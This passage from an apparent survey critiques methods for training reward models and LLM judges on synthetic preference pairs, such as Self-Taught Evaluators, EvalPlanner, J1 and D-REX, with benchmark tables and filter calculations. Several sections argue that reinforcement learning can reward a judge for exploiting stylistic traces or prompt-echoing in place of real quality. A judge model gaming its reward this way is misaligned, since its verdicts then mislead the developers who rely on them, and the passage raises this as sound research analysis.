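The median of these estimated weights was closer to 1 for RMBoost than for RLCD. In both methods the chosen response is usually longer than the rejected one, but the ratio of their lengths is also closer to that in the human-labelled data for RMBoost.

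The derivation has a gap, because the full formulas also contain the probability that the label is correct for the given pair of responses. Shen and colleagues drop this term because swapping the responses in every pair would make both labels equally common. That is true of the dataset as a whole, but for any particular pair one label is still right and the other wrong. Dropping the term amounts to assuming that the constructed labels contain no errors, which is hard to reconcile with a check that rejects a quarter of them.

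Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, also raise the problem of distribution shift, objecting that RLCD pairs may not resemble anything the model under training would write. In their method, that model writes 64 responses to each prompt and an existing preference model picks the best and the worst. Added to human-labelled data, these pairs improved reward models more than RLCD pairs did.

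Shen and colleagues found the opposite order, with RLCD ahead of West-of-N in all 24 of their comparisons. The results may differ because the studies used different generators. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Pace and colleagues used the LLaMA-written pairs that Yang and colleagues had released, while Shen and colleagues had PaLM 2-L write new pairs from much more detailed prompts. The quality of RLCD data seems to depend heavily on how well the generator can follow an instruction to write a bad response.

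Neither Yang and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues report a response-only test, so we don't know how well a classifier could predict the labels without the prompt. The RLCD pairs are public, so anyone could run one. For harmlessness, a high score would be hard to interpret, because the classifier could be detecting real harm. Summaries like the one about the tow truck would make a clearer test. A reader can't tell from the worse summary alone that a fact is missing, so a classifier that could pick it out without the post would probably be relying on its length or some other artifact.

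## Self-Taught Evaluators: a good answer to an altered instruction

RLCD and RMBoost both get a rejected response by asking the generator to do badly in some way. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) instead gets one by asking for a good answer to a different question, and uses the resulting pairs to train an LLM judge without human preference labels. The judge writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict of A or B. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%, while GPT-4 scored 84.3%. But just over half of the gain comes from one category of the benchmark, and about half of the pairs in that category were built in nearly the same way as the training data.

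### From a user's prompt to a training example

The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues had Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, sort them by type. They kept 20,582 prompts from the reasoning category, which they expected to be challenging. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Mixtral answers the prompt in the ordinary way. This answer becomes the chosen response.
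2. Mixtral gets the prompt and its own first answer, and writes an altered instruction that is closely related but different in meaning. It then answers the altered instruction as well as it can. This second answer becomes the rejected response to the original prompt.
3. A judge compares the two responses 15 times. Wang and colleagues pick one judgment at random from those whose verdict matches the label, and drop the pair if none does.
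4. They balance the data so that A and B are the right verdict equally often, and fine-tune Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to write the judgments they kept.

They then repeat the judging and fine-tuning, using the newly trained model as the judge. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original Llama model, so a round affects the next only through the judgments.

Mixtral therefore wrote both responses in every pair, so Llama could not learn to tell them apart by which model wrote them. The first round was not entirely self-taught, because Mixtral also wrote the judgments that Llama learned from. The method also works with a single model, but less well. In a separate run, Llama wrote the responses and judgments itself, and the trained judge scored 81.4% after one round, compared with 83.9% when Mixtral wrote them.

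### One altered instruction

One training prompt shown in the paper is "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". The chosen response divides the difference of 4,200 by 12,000 and gives about 35%.

A clean alteration might have changed 12,000 to 13,000. The answer would then be about 24.6%, which is right for the new question but wrong for the original.

The actual rejected response is less useful. It gives the percentage *increase* from 12,000 to 16,200, presumably because the altered instruction asked for that, and it reaches the same answer of about 35% with the same working, line by line. The two responses are equally good, so the label is arbitrary.

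The judgment that Llama learned from this pair rates both calculations as correct and gives the two responses equal marks on four of five criteria. The chosen response scores one point higher on the fifth because it uses the term "percentage difference", which is close to the user's wording. An example like this teaches the judge to prefer the response that echoes the prompt. This is only one pair, picked as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are.

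### Why this should leave fewer traces

RLCD generates the rejected response by prompting for something bad, which can affect the response's tone and vocabulary throughout. Self-Taught Evaluators prompts for a good answer both times, but the rejected one answers an altered instruction.

We can say what it would take to leave no trace in the response at all. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the generator answers instruction x with y, and φ(x′|x) the probability that it alters x into x′. Suppose it answers every instruction in the same way, whether a user or a model wrote it. Then the two sides of a pair come from

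p⁺(y|x) = p(y|x) and p⁻(y|x) = Σ φ(x′|x) p(y|x′),

where the sum runs over all altered instructions x′. A classifier in a response-only test doesn't see x, so it faces the average of each distribution over all prompts. If the altered instructions as a whole are distributed like the original ones, the two averages are identical and no classifier can beat 50%.

A reward model that sees the prompt can still do well. If the two responses are independent given the prompt, the log-ratio formula gives the ideal reward as

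r(x, y) = log p(y|x) − log Σ φ(x′|x) p(y|x′),

plus a constant for each prompt. This is high when y is a much likelier answer to x than to the questions near x, so it measures how well a response fits its prompt. It's a useful thing to measure, but it leaves out a lot. If Mixtral makes up citations equally often whatever the question, for example, they carry no penalty. We should therefore expect altered instructions to teach relevance better than correctness. The formula applies only loosely to an LLM judge that learns from written judgments, but the benchmark results below fit this expectation fairly well.

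### What may remain

The real template departs from this ideal in several ways. Mixtral writes the second answer with the first in its context, so the two aren't independent. This may help, because a second answer that copies the layout of the first (as in the percentage example) differs from it less in style. But Mixtral could also avoid phrases it has just used, and then the rejected responses would contain fewer of its most common phrases.

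The template also asks for an answer that is *not* a good response to the original question, which is a weak form of RLCD's negative prompt. A generator can meet this condition just by answering the altered instruction, but it could also make the answer slightly worse as a further way of meeting it.

Another difference is that people wrote the original instructions, often as fragments without a question mark, while Mixtral wrote the altered ones. If Mixtral's instructions are tidier, the answers to them may be tidier too. The answer to the altered instruction also comes at the end of a longer output in a fixed format, which could affect its length or opening.

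A judge could also pick the right response in many pairs by matching words with the original prompt, without working out whether either response answers the question. A response-only test can't detect this overlap in wording.

Wang and colleagues did not run a response-only test or compare the judge with simple word matching, so the size of these traces is unknown.

### What the filter removes

The filter drops a pair only if none of the 15 judgments matches the label. If the judge agrees with the label with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the pair survives with probability

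1 − (1 − p)¹⁵.

| Chance that one judgment matches the label | Chance that the pair survives |
|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

This filter is lenient. Even if the judge prefers the rejected response nine times out of ten, the pair still passes about four times out of five, and one of the rare judgments that agree with the label goes into the training data. Pairs of equally good responses nearly always pass, as the percentage example did, and the judge then learns from whatever reason it gave for choosing the response labelled as better.

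The filter drops pairs where the judge almost always disagrees with the label. Some of these pairs are mislabelled, for example because the altered instruction was a paraphrase and the second answer turned out better. In others, the label is right but the judge reliably prefers the rejected response. A judge could learn the most from these correctly labelled pairs, but the filter can't separate them from the mislabelled ones.

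Wang and colleagues expect the training set to grow as the judge improves and finds correct judgments for more pairs, which they call a kind of automatic curriculum. This is plausible for the hard pairs. But a judge that had learned to rely on an artifact would also agree with the labels more often, so a growing training set is weak evidence that the judge has improved.

The filter also checks only the verdict. The chosen response is Mixtral's unverified attempt at a fairly difficult prompt, and some of these attempts must be wrong. The label can still be right in such a pair, because a wrong answer to the prompt may be better than an answer to a different one. But a judgment that praises a faulty calculation in the chosen response passes the filter as easily as one that points out the fault.

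### Five rounds on RewardBench

Here are the scores for the original model and the trained judge. Rounds 2 and 4 fall in between overall, at 86.0% and 87.7%.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| After round 1 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| After round 3 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 87.5 |
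| After round 5 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 88.3 |

The overall scores aren't quite comparable. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *RewardBench* that the benchmark's overall score originally included a fifth category of older test sets at half weight. The original model's 75.4 includes that category, but the trained judge's scores are plain averages of the four categories in the table. Averaged the same way, the original model scores 76.1, so the gain is 12.3 points instead of 12.9.

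Of those 12.3 points, Chat Hard contributes 6.3, Safety 5.6 and Reasoning only 0.6, while Chat subtracts about 0.3. Reasoning's small contribution is odd, because all the training prompts came from the reasoning category of WildChat. The Reasoning score fell by almost 3 points between rounds 3 and 5.

The category's makeup suggests why. Half of its weight is on mathematics, where each pair contains a reference solution and an incorrect solution written by a model. The other half is on pairs of correct and buggy code. Both responses in a pair address the right question, so a judge has to find the error. The mathematics half is close to a crude transfer test because the two solutions have different authors.

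Wang and colleagues also trained judges for one round on other kinds of pairs, and these runs help to separate the effects.

| Training pairs | Overall | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.4 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Altered instructions, reasoning prompts | 83.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
| Altered instructions, coding prompts | 79.4 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
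| Right and wrong answers to GSM8K problems | 79.3 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Human-labelled pairs about harmlessness | 79.6 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |

The GSM8K pairs, which contain natural errors, gave the best Reasoning score of the four but did not help on Chat Hard. One would expect this if a model learns mainly relevance from altered instructions and correctness from natural errors, although 1.4 points is a small difference for single runs.

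Safety rose by at least 10 points with every source, including school mathematics. Most of that gain probably comes from practice at judging, or from the judgments the model imitates, and little of it from altered instructions. Who wrote the judgments can matter a lot. On Mixtral's responses, training on Mixtral's judgments gave 85.7% on Safety, while training on Llama's own judgments gave 72.8%.

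### What Chat Hard contains

Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a benchmark that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built to find out whether LLM judges notice when a response fails to follow the instruction. Lambert and colleagues list the parts of the category:

| Part | Pairs | Source of the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
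| Neighbor | 134 | An answer to a similar instruction from the same dataset |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to an instruction that GPT-4 altered |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's deliberately unhelpful answer |
| Manual | 46 | Construction by hand |
| Natural | 100 | Existing preference data, with checks and edits |
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | An ordinary response with a slightly lower rating |

The first two parts make up 226 of the 456 pairs, and their rejected responses answer similar but different instructions, so these test pairs are built the same way as the training pairs. For GPTInst, the requests for a new instruction are also worded alike. Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an input "highly relevant to but different from" the given one, whose correct response should not be correct for the original, and Wang and colleagues asked Mixtral for one that is "highly relevant but not semantically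 identical".

The GPTInst examples also suggest what Mixtral may have produced. One original asks what the phrase "smaller fish to fry" means, and the altered version cleanly changes the question to ask about "bigger fish to fry". Another asks why we feel remorse when we perceive our actions as immoral. GPT-4 altered it to ask why we feel guilt when we believe our behaviour is unethical, which is a paraphrase, so a good answer to one would also suit the other. A third is impossible because the speaker, at 14, was half as old as a brother who is now 14. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to swap phrases for related ones, with less variety than in Neighbor, and that ChatGPT failed at the task almost every time. They checked every pair by hand and repaired or discarded the bad ones, whereas Wang and colleagues had only the filter.

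A shared construction would be most worrying if it meant shared artifacts, and LLMBar's design makes that less likely. In Neighbor, a weak model usually wrote the chosen response and a stronger model or a person wrote the rejected one, so the more polished response tends to be the wrong one. Zeng and colleagues then discarded candidates that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right. A reward model trained on human preferences scored only 38% on Neighbor and 30% on GPTInst, well below chance. Any stylistic traces in Mixtral's answers probably don't help much here. Word matching might help, since it would work on both sets.

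The run with coding prompts is further evidence against a simple overlap effect. As far as the paper describes it, that run used the same construction, yet its Chat Hard score fell to 55.9%. So training on altered instructions doesn't always raise the score, and the type of prompt also matters.

The Chat Hard score most likely rose because the judge learned to check which question a response answers, an ability many reward models lacked. But Chat Hard tests this ability far more heavily than ordinary use would, because only a small share of bad responses in practice answer a slightly different question. If the Chat Hard score had not changed, the final judge would have scored 82.0% overall, a gain of about 6 points, nearly all from Safety.

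Wang and colleagues report only the score for the whole category, without separate scores for parts such as Natural and MT-Bench Hard. A gain on those two would show that the judge had also improved on ordinary responses.

### Asking outright for a bad answer

To test the construction, Wang and colleagues also asked the generator directly for a bad response to the original prompt, and otherwise trained the judge as before. This judge scored 80.7% overall, against 83.8% for the one trained with altered instructions (their table gives 83.5% for what appears to be the same run). Both judges clearly beat the original model.

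The overlap with Chat Hard complicates the comparison. The category has 226 pairs with answers to similar instructions and only 47 where the generator was asked outright to be unhelpful, a ratio of nearly five to one that favours the altered-instruction judge. Each category has a quarter of the weight, so a 12-point difference on Chat Hard alone would explain the whole gap. The paper gives only the overall score for the cruder method, so readers can't check whether it does.

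The making of LLMBar provides independent support for altering instructions. For its GPTOut subset, Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers that look right but don't help, and most of the results were either correct or obviously bad. For example, when asked why 4/16 equals 1/4, GPT-4 wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. A judge learns very little from rejecting an answer that bad, and labeling a correct answer as rejected is a mistake. A capable model can more easily write a plausible answer that is wrong for the prompt by answering a different question.

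### Tests with human labels

Two of the original tests use ordinary responses that people had rated or compared. HelpSteer2 contains responses with human ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and Wang and colleagues counted the response with the higher total rating as the better one. MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbot answers, and Wang and colleagues left out the ties.

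| Test | Original model | After round 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, four categories | 76.1 | 88.3 | 12.3 |
| HelpSteer2, average of both orders | 65.5 | 71.0 | 5.5 |
| HelpSteer2, right in both orders | 56.5 | 60.6 | 4.1 |
| MT-Bench | 77.8 | 78.9 | 1.1 |

The gains are much smaller than on RewardBench. On MT-Bench this may be partly a ceiling effect, since people disagree about these answers and GPT-4 reached only 79.1%. The score also varied between rounds, falling to 77.5% after the fourth, so a gain of 1.1 points could be noise. The improvement on HelpSteer2 is more convincing, at 2.9 points after the first round and 5.9 after the fourth. Training on altered instructions does seem to help with judging ordinary responses, but the effect is about half as large as on RewardBench.

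The trained judge still favored the response in the second position. On RewardBench it scored 91.1% when the better response always came second and 85.5% when the better response always came first, even though its training data had an equal number of each verdict.

### Altered instructions against human labels

Wang and colleagues also trained the same Llama model as a judge on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 human annotations. After one round, this judge scored 85.6% on RewardBench, compared with 83.9% for the judge trained on altered instructions. After further rounds, the judge trained on human annotations reached 87.0%, while the one trained on altered instructions reached 88.3%. They conclude that their method does better without human labels.

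The lead depends on Chat Hard, where training on altered instructions scored 84.2% and training on human labels scored 77.2% in the last round of each. Human labels are slightly ahead on the average of the other three categories, at 90.3% to 89.7%, and lead on Reasoning by 85.1% to 81.0%. A conventional reward model, which outputs a score without written reasoning, reached 88.8% overall and 90.7% on Reasoning when trained on HelpSteer2.

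Combining the two kinds of data didn't help much. The best mixtures scored 85.8% after one round, compared with 85.6% for HelpSteer2 alone. In RMBoost, by contrast, adding constructed pairs to ordinary ones improved nearly every result. One possible reason is that a 70-billion-parameter model already has much of the ability the extra pairs could add, and mainly needs some training in the format of judging.

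Still, matching human labels this closely without collecting any is a good result, though it doesn't show that the constructed labels are better than human ones.

### Later tests by other groups and benchmarks

In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a Self-Taught Evaluator on newer benchmarks. Several of these researchers also worked on the original paper, but this judge scores 90.0% on RewardBench, so it isn't the original paper's judge. They don't say which model it started from. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is the closest available comparison.

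| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Self-Taught Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.0 | 90.0 |
| RM-Bench | 64.9 | 73.6 |
| FollowBenchEval | 44.4 | 46.8 |
| JudgeBench | 50.3 | 48.3 |

On the last three benchmarks, a judge gets credit only if it picks the better response in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The gain is large on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content and isn't swayed by differences in style. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses to difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. The trained judge did no better on it than the untrained model, and the difference of 2 points amounts to seven pairs.

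FollowBenchEval is the most interesting of these for altered instructions because its rejected responses contain natural errors in following instructions, the kind of fault an altered instruction is supposed to imitate. In each pair, one model wrote both responses while trying to follow a list of constraints, such as a word limit, and only one response met them all. The Self-Taught Evaluator got five more of the 205 pairs right than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a difference well within the noise. Learning to notice that a response answers a different question apparently doesn't help much with noticing that it breaks one constraint out of five.

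Saha and colleagues nevertheless trained their own judge partly on 17,588 of the WildChat pairs. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reused about 17,000 of the pairs as checkable labels for reinforcement learning.

An outside group at Salesforce tested judges on a more practical task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, had each judge choose the best of ten responses from the same generator, on mathematics, code and general instructions. Their score is

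h = (judge − greedy) / (oracle − greedy),

where "judge" is the average quality of the responses the judge picked, "greedy" is the quality of the generator's default response, and "oracle" is what a perfect judge would achieve. A score of 0 means that the judge adds nothing over the default response, and 1 means that it is perfect.

The 70B Self-Taught Evaluator scored 0.095, a little under a tenth of the possible improvement, while random choice scored −0.193. Two other 70B judges, SFR-Judge and Skywork-Critic, scored 0.171 and 0.177, though they lead the Self-Taught Evaluator by only about 3 points on RewardBench. They also trained on far more pairs (680,000 and 80,000, against about 20,000), so the gap may not be due to how the pairs were constructed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks differ because RewardBench often pairs responses from different generators, which lets a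 judge find the better one partly by its style. This is much harder when all ten responses come from the same model.

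## EvalPlanner and J1: altered-instruction pairs for judges that reason

Two overlapping teams at Meta reused the altered-instruction pairs from Self-Taught Evaluators but changed how the judge learns from them. The original judge learned to imitate judgments that matched the label. EvalPlanner, by Saha and colleagues (January 2025), also learns from judgments that did not match it. J1, by Whitehouse and colleagues, uses the label as the reward in reinforcement learning. Both judges improve much more on natural errors than the original did, but their training also more strongly rewards them for exploiting anything that predicts the label.

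### Two sources of pairs

EvalPlanner and J1 each train on about 22,000 pairs. About 17,000 of these use WildChat prompts, and the rejected response is a good answer to an altered instruction. The rest, 4,141 pairs in EvalPlanner and about 5,000 in J1, use MATH, a dataset of competition problems with known answers.

To make the MATH pairs, Saha and colleagues had Mixtral attempt each problem several times. Attempts that reached the right final answer became chosen responses, and the others became rejected ones. J1 also takes its rejected solutions from a model's failed attempts. The errors are natural, and the labels come from an answer key. A solution with a wrong final answer must contain a mistake, but one with the right answer may also contain faulty reasoning.

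There is no answer key to check the WildChat labels against. Whitehouse and colleagues show one pair in which the alteration worked well. The user describes three objects in a line (the table is right of the bag and left of the box, and the bag is right of the box) and asks whether this is possible, which it isn't. The altered instruction changes the positions to make the arrangement possible, so the rejected response gives the wrong answer to the original puzzle.

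A judge can get this pair right by solving the puzzle, or by noticing that the rejected response restates different facts from the ones in the prompt, which takes no logic. An altered instruction can also be tidier than the original. Here it drops the user's "take a deep breath" and "My survival depends on your answer being correct".

### EvalPlanner: preferences over the judge's own reasoning

EvalPlanner splits a judgment into a plan, its execution and a verdict. The judge first writes the plan from the instruction alone. For a coding problem, the plan might list test cases to try. The judge then reads both responses, follows the plan to compare them and picks the better one.

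For each training pair, the judge samples five plans and carries out each one eight times, four times with the responses in each order, for a total of 40 judgments. Saha and colleagues count a judgment as correct if its verdict matches the label, and they drop the pair if no judgment is correct. They then pair correct judgments with incorrect ones that followed the same plan, and train the judge on these new pairs with DPO. The labels on the original pairs (which response is better) therefore determine the labels on the new pairs (which reasoning is better).

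Saha and colleagues start with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They fine-tune the model on correct judgments from 5,000 pairs, half from each source, and then run DPO. A second round of DPO uses the remaining pairs, about 17,000, with new judgments from the updated judge.

The judge writes its plan without seeing the responses, so the plan can't refer to traces in them. The execution can refer to them, and DPO compares executions of the same plan, so DPO could still reinforce the use of a trace.

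The version based on Llama-3.1 scored 93.9% on RewardBench, up from 84.0% for the untrained model. Training on 5,000 pairs gave 92.3%, and training on all 22,000 in a single round gave 92.5%, so most of the remaining gain came from sampling new judgments between rounds.

A smaller experiment with 2,500 MATH pairs shows how much the training method matters. Training the judge to give only a verdict raised the score from 84.0% to 86.2%. Training it to imitate correct judgments raised the score to 86.8%, and adding DPO brought it to 90.5%.

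### What each source of pairs taught

Saha and colleagues also trained EvalPlanner on 2,500 pairs from each source separately. This is the most useful experiment in either paper for separating constructed negatives from natural errors.

| Training pairs | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| 2,500 WildChat (altered instructions) | 98.3 | 82.9 | 91.7 | 89.3 |
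| 2,500 MATH (natural errors) | 98.6 | 79.8 | 90.1 | 93.4 |

The averages are almost identical, at about 90.5%. Each source did best on the category that contains pairs like its own, which is Chat Hard for altered instructions and Reasoning for wrong solutions.

However, the MATH pairs alone raised Chat Hard by 9.6 points, about three quarters of the 12.7-point gain from the WildChat pairs. Familiarity with altered instructions can't explain this gain, because this judge never trained on any. In the Self-Taught Evaluators experiments, training on school mathematics left Chat Hard unchanged. Those experiments used a different starting model, different problems and a different training method. I suspect that optimizing the reasoning accounts for much of the difference in results.

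### J1: the label as a reward

Whitehouse and colleagues train J1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), so they need no ready-made sets of good and bad judgments. The judge reads a prompt and two responses, reasons in writing and gives a verdict. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO samples several judgments of the same input, here five, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

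Each pair appears in both orders within the same training batch. A judge that always picks the first response is therefore right exactly half the time, which is no better than guessing. A stricter version gives the reward only if the judge is right in both orders.

This worked, but most of the apparent gain on JudgeBench came from more consistent verdicts. The share of pairs that the 8B model judged correctly in both orders rose from 32.3% to 42.0%, while its accuracy averaged over the two orders rose only from 54.9% to 57.3%.

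Showing the judge both orders removes position as a cue, but a trace in the rejected response is present in either order. The prompt also tells the judge to ignore length, but the reward doesn't enforce this.

### Why a wrong label does more damage here

Whitehouse and colleagues call the reward verifiable because a program can check whether a verdict matches the label, but for the WildChat pairs, nothing checks whether the label is correct.

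Suppose the two responses are equally good in one pair out of ten. A judge that compares quality perfectly can only guess on those pairs, so its average reward is 0.95. Suppose also that some trace identifies the rejected response in 98% of pairs. A judge that follows the trace, and guesses when it is missing, averages 0.99. Reinforcement learning favors the second judge, because the trace can predict the label even when the responses are equally good.

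Mislabeled pairs can also reward bad arguments directly. If the judge correctly prefers the "rejected" response nine times out of ten, there is still a 41% chance that at least one of five judgments matches the wrong label. When exactly one does, GRPO reinforces that judgment four times as strongly as it discourages each of the other four. The updated judge then generates the next judgments, so a line of reasoning that earns rewards can become more common during training.

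The reward also does not depend on how the judge reached its verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that this kind of training gives every token in a judgment the same credit and does not directly supervise the parts where the judge chooses and weighs its criteria. A judge could pick a response because of its wording, write a plausible paragraph about accuracy, and receive the full reward.

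### Results on natural errors

Neither paper reports a response-only test, so the best evidence comes from benchmarks with ordinary responses. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has many such responses. In its Correctness half, four models answered questions from benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA (difficult science questions), and the labels come from checking the answers.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | EvalPlanner | J1 |
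|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval, right in both orders | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

Both judges in the table started from the same Llama model. Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to select their models, so J1's score on it is not an independent test. The two papers also describe the RM-Bench measure differently, so the scores in that row may not be comparable.

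On FollowBenchEval, which tests whether a judge detects broken constraints, the gains are 13 and 17 points, compared with about 2 for the Self-Taught Evaluator over its closest comparison. A judge that had learned only construction artifacts should not improve this much on natural errors. But the gains can't all be credited to altered instructions, because both judges also trained on natural errors from MATH. J1's largest gain on PPE Correctness was 12.9 points, on MATH problems, compared with 5.0 on instructions with checkable constraints. Whitehouse and colleagues did not train J1 on each source separately.

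EvalPlanner's results also depend on the starting model. With Llama-3.1, it scored 50.9% on JudgeBench, almost the same as the untrained model's 50.3%.

The other half of PPE contains human preferences between chatbot responses. The main results give only a combined PPE score, but the score for the human half can be calculated from that and the Correctness score. If the two halves count equally, J1-Llama-70B agrees with people on about 66.3% of pairs, compared with 65.9% for the untrained model. The best 32B version gains about the same amount, while the 8B version gains around 4 points. There may be a ceiling effect, as on MT-Bench, but at the larger sizes the training seems to have made J1 better at spotting errors without bringing it much closer to human preferences.

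### The same pairs without reasoning

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on J1's pairs, starting from the same 8B Llama model. The published table appears to have swapped the headings for JudgeBench and RM-Bench, since J1's RM-Bench score elsewhere in the paper is 73.4%. With the headings corrected, the accuracies are:

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry reward model | J1 (8B) |
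|---|---|---|
| PPE, both halves | 57.5 | 59.8 |
| RewardBench | 82.6 | 85.7 |
| RM-Bench | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| JudgeBench | 51.1 | 58.5 |
| FollowBenchEval | 67.8 | 68.8 |

The reward model does nearly as well as J1 on most of these benchmarks, but it performs at chance on JudgeBench. Training on the pairs was enough for it to score 82.6% on RewardBench but did not help it tell right from wrong in GPT-4o's answers to hard questions. J1 probably does better there because it can work through a question before deciding, although the untrained Llama model could already do some of this.

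A reward model that scores each response separately also gives the same verdict in either order. If FollowBenchEval counted a pair as correct only when the verdict was right in both orders, the reward model would still score 67.8%, while J1 drops to 48.3%.

The printed examples of J1's reasoning are consistent with this. On a problem about sums of subsets, the judge works out the answer, 105, and then finds the faulty addition in the wrong solution. On a question about protective equipment, it chooses the response that is more concise and that opens with the user's condition that only qualified persons may do the work. The first approach would work on any wrong solution, while the second relies on how closely a response echoes the prompt, which is also a good way to spot answers to altered instructions. These are only a few selected examples, and a written explanation doesn't prove what determined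 the verdict.

### Comparisons with human-labeled data

Neither paper trains the same judge on human-labeled pairs, so the comparisons are with other groups' models. The closest match is Skywork-Critic, which also builds on Llama-3.1-70B. Saha and colleagues describe the data behind such earlier judges as primarily human-annotated. Starting from the same model, EvalPlanner scored higher than Skywork-Critic on RewardBench (93.9% to 93.3%), RM-Bench (80.0% to 74.1%) and FollowBenchEval (56.6% to 52.2%), but lower on JudgeBench (50.9% to 57.1%). The two judges differ in training method as well as data.

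Whitehouse and colleagues cite J1's lead over DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a judge trained on 237,000 pairs, as evidence for the quality of their synthetic data. On PPE Correctness, their best model scored 76.8% and DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8%. But J1's starting model, Qwen3-32B, scored 66.5% before this training, so 6.7 points of the 17-point lead did not come from the synthetic pairs.

### What judges published in 2026 train on

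Judges published in 2026 get their labels in several ways, often depending on what developers can check. *JURIST* (2026) trains a judge of computer programs by reinforcement learning, much like J1, but labels candidate solutions by running them against test cases. Its negatives are therefore sampled errors rather than constructed ones. This works because code can be run, so the method can't be used for most WildChat prompts.

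For prompts without a checkable answer, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes its labels from a stronger "gold-standard" judge. The reasoning judges are first trained to imitate the stronger judge's reasoning and verdicts, then trained with GRPO to match its scores. Because this choice was made for experimental control, so that one judge could supply the labels for both training and evaluation, it isn't evidence that altered instructions work badly.

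In a poster for J1, Whitehouse and colleagues describe a follow-up that trains J1 as an "on-policy" reward model. The term normally means that the training responses come from the same model whose responses the judge will later score, which would reduce the distribution shift that constructed negatives cause. The paper on this work, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), also builds a large set of problems whose reference answers come from a majority vote over eight attempts by a model. These labels are reliable only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong answer.

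Other developers still construct their negatives. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* trains a judge to tell original continuations of a text from corrupted ones. Without this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 45–56%, depending on the type of text, and a 70B model scored 66–85%. The models tended to prefer continuations that felt complete over ones that fitted the context. Training helped, but the test pairs come from the same corruption process, so it's unclear from these scores alone whether the judge would also catch natural errors.

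*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses 11,346 synthetic pairs for training, including tutoring replies that a model improved or degraded in particular respects. Its test set has 414 pairs based on human preferences. People compared 337 of these directly, and the rest are inferred by transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C).

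## D-REX and SeaPO: outputs made worse by degrees

The pipelines described so far make one bad response for each good one. Making outputs worse by degrees produces a ranked series instead. The idea comes from robotics and video games, where researchers can compare a learned reward with the true one.

### D-REX: ranking behaviour by its noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, wanted a machine to learn a task from mediocre demonstrations and end up better than the demonstrator. Their method is Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX):

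1. Train a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) to copy the demonstrator.
2. Run this cloned policy many times, replacing each action with a random one with probability ε. Raise ε in steps from near 0 to 1.
3. Rank the runs by noise, so that a run with a lower ε counts as better.
4. Train a reward model on pairs from the ranking, then train a new policy to maximize that reward.

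The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the rewards for all the situations in a run added up to give its score. Nobody judges the runs, so the labels are only right if more noise means worse behaviour. Brown and colleagues support this assumption with a simple calculation. If the cloned policy picks the best action with probability β, and a random action is almost never the best one, the expected share of mistakes is

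1 − β(1 − ε).

With β = 0.6, the calculated mistake rate is 40% without noise, 70% at ε = 0.5 and 100% at ε = 1. The calculation counts mistakes but ignores how serious each one is. Still, when Brown and colleagues measured performance on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, it fell almost steadily as they added noise.

The final policy beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, counting the best of three training runs per task. Noisy runs may end sooner, so the reward model might have learned only to reward survival. To check this, Brown and colleagues trained another policy with a fixed reward of 1 for every time step.

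| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Fixed reward for surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
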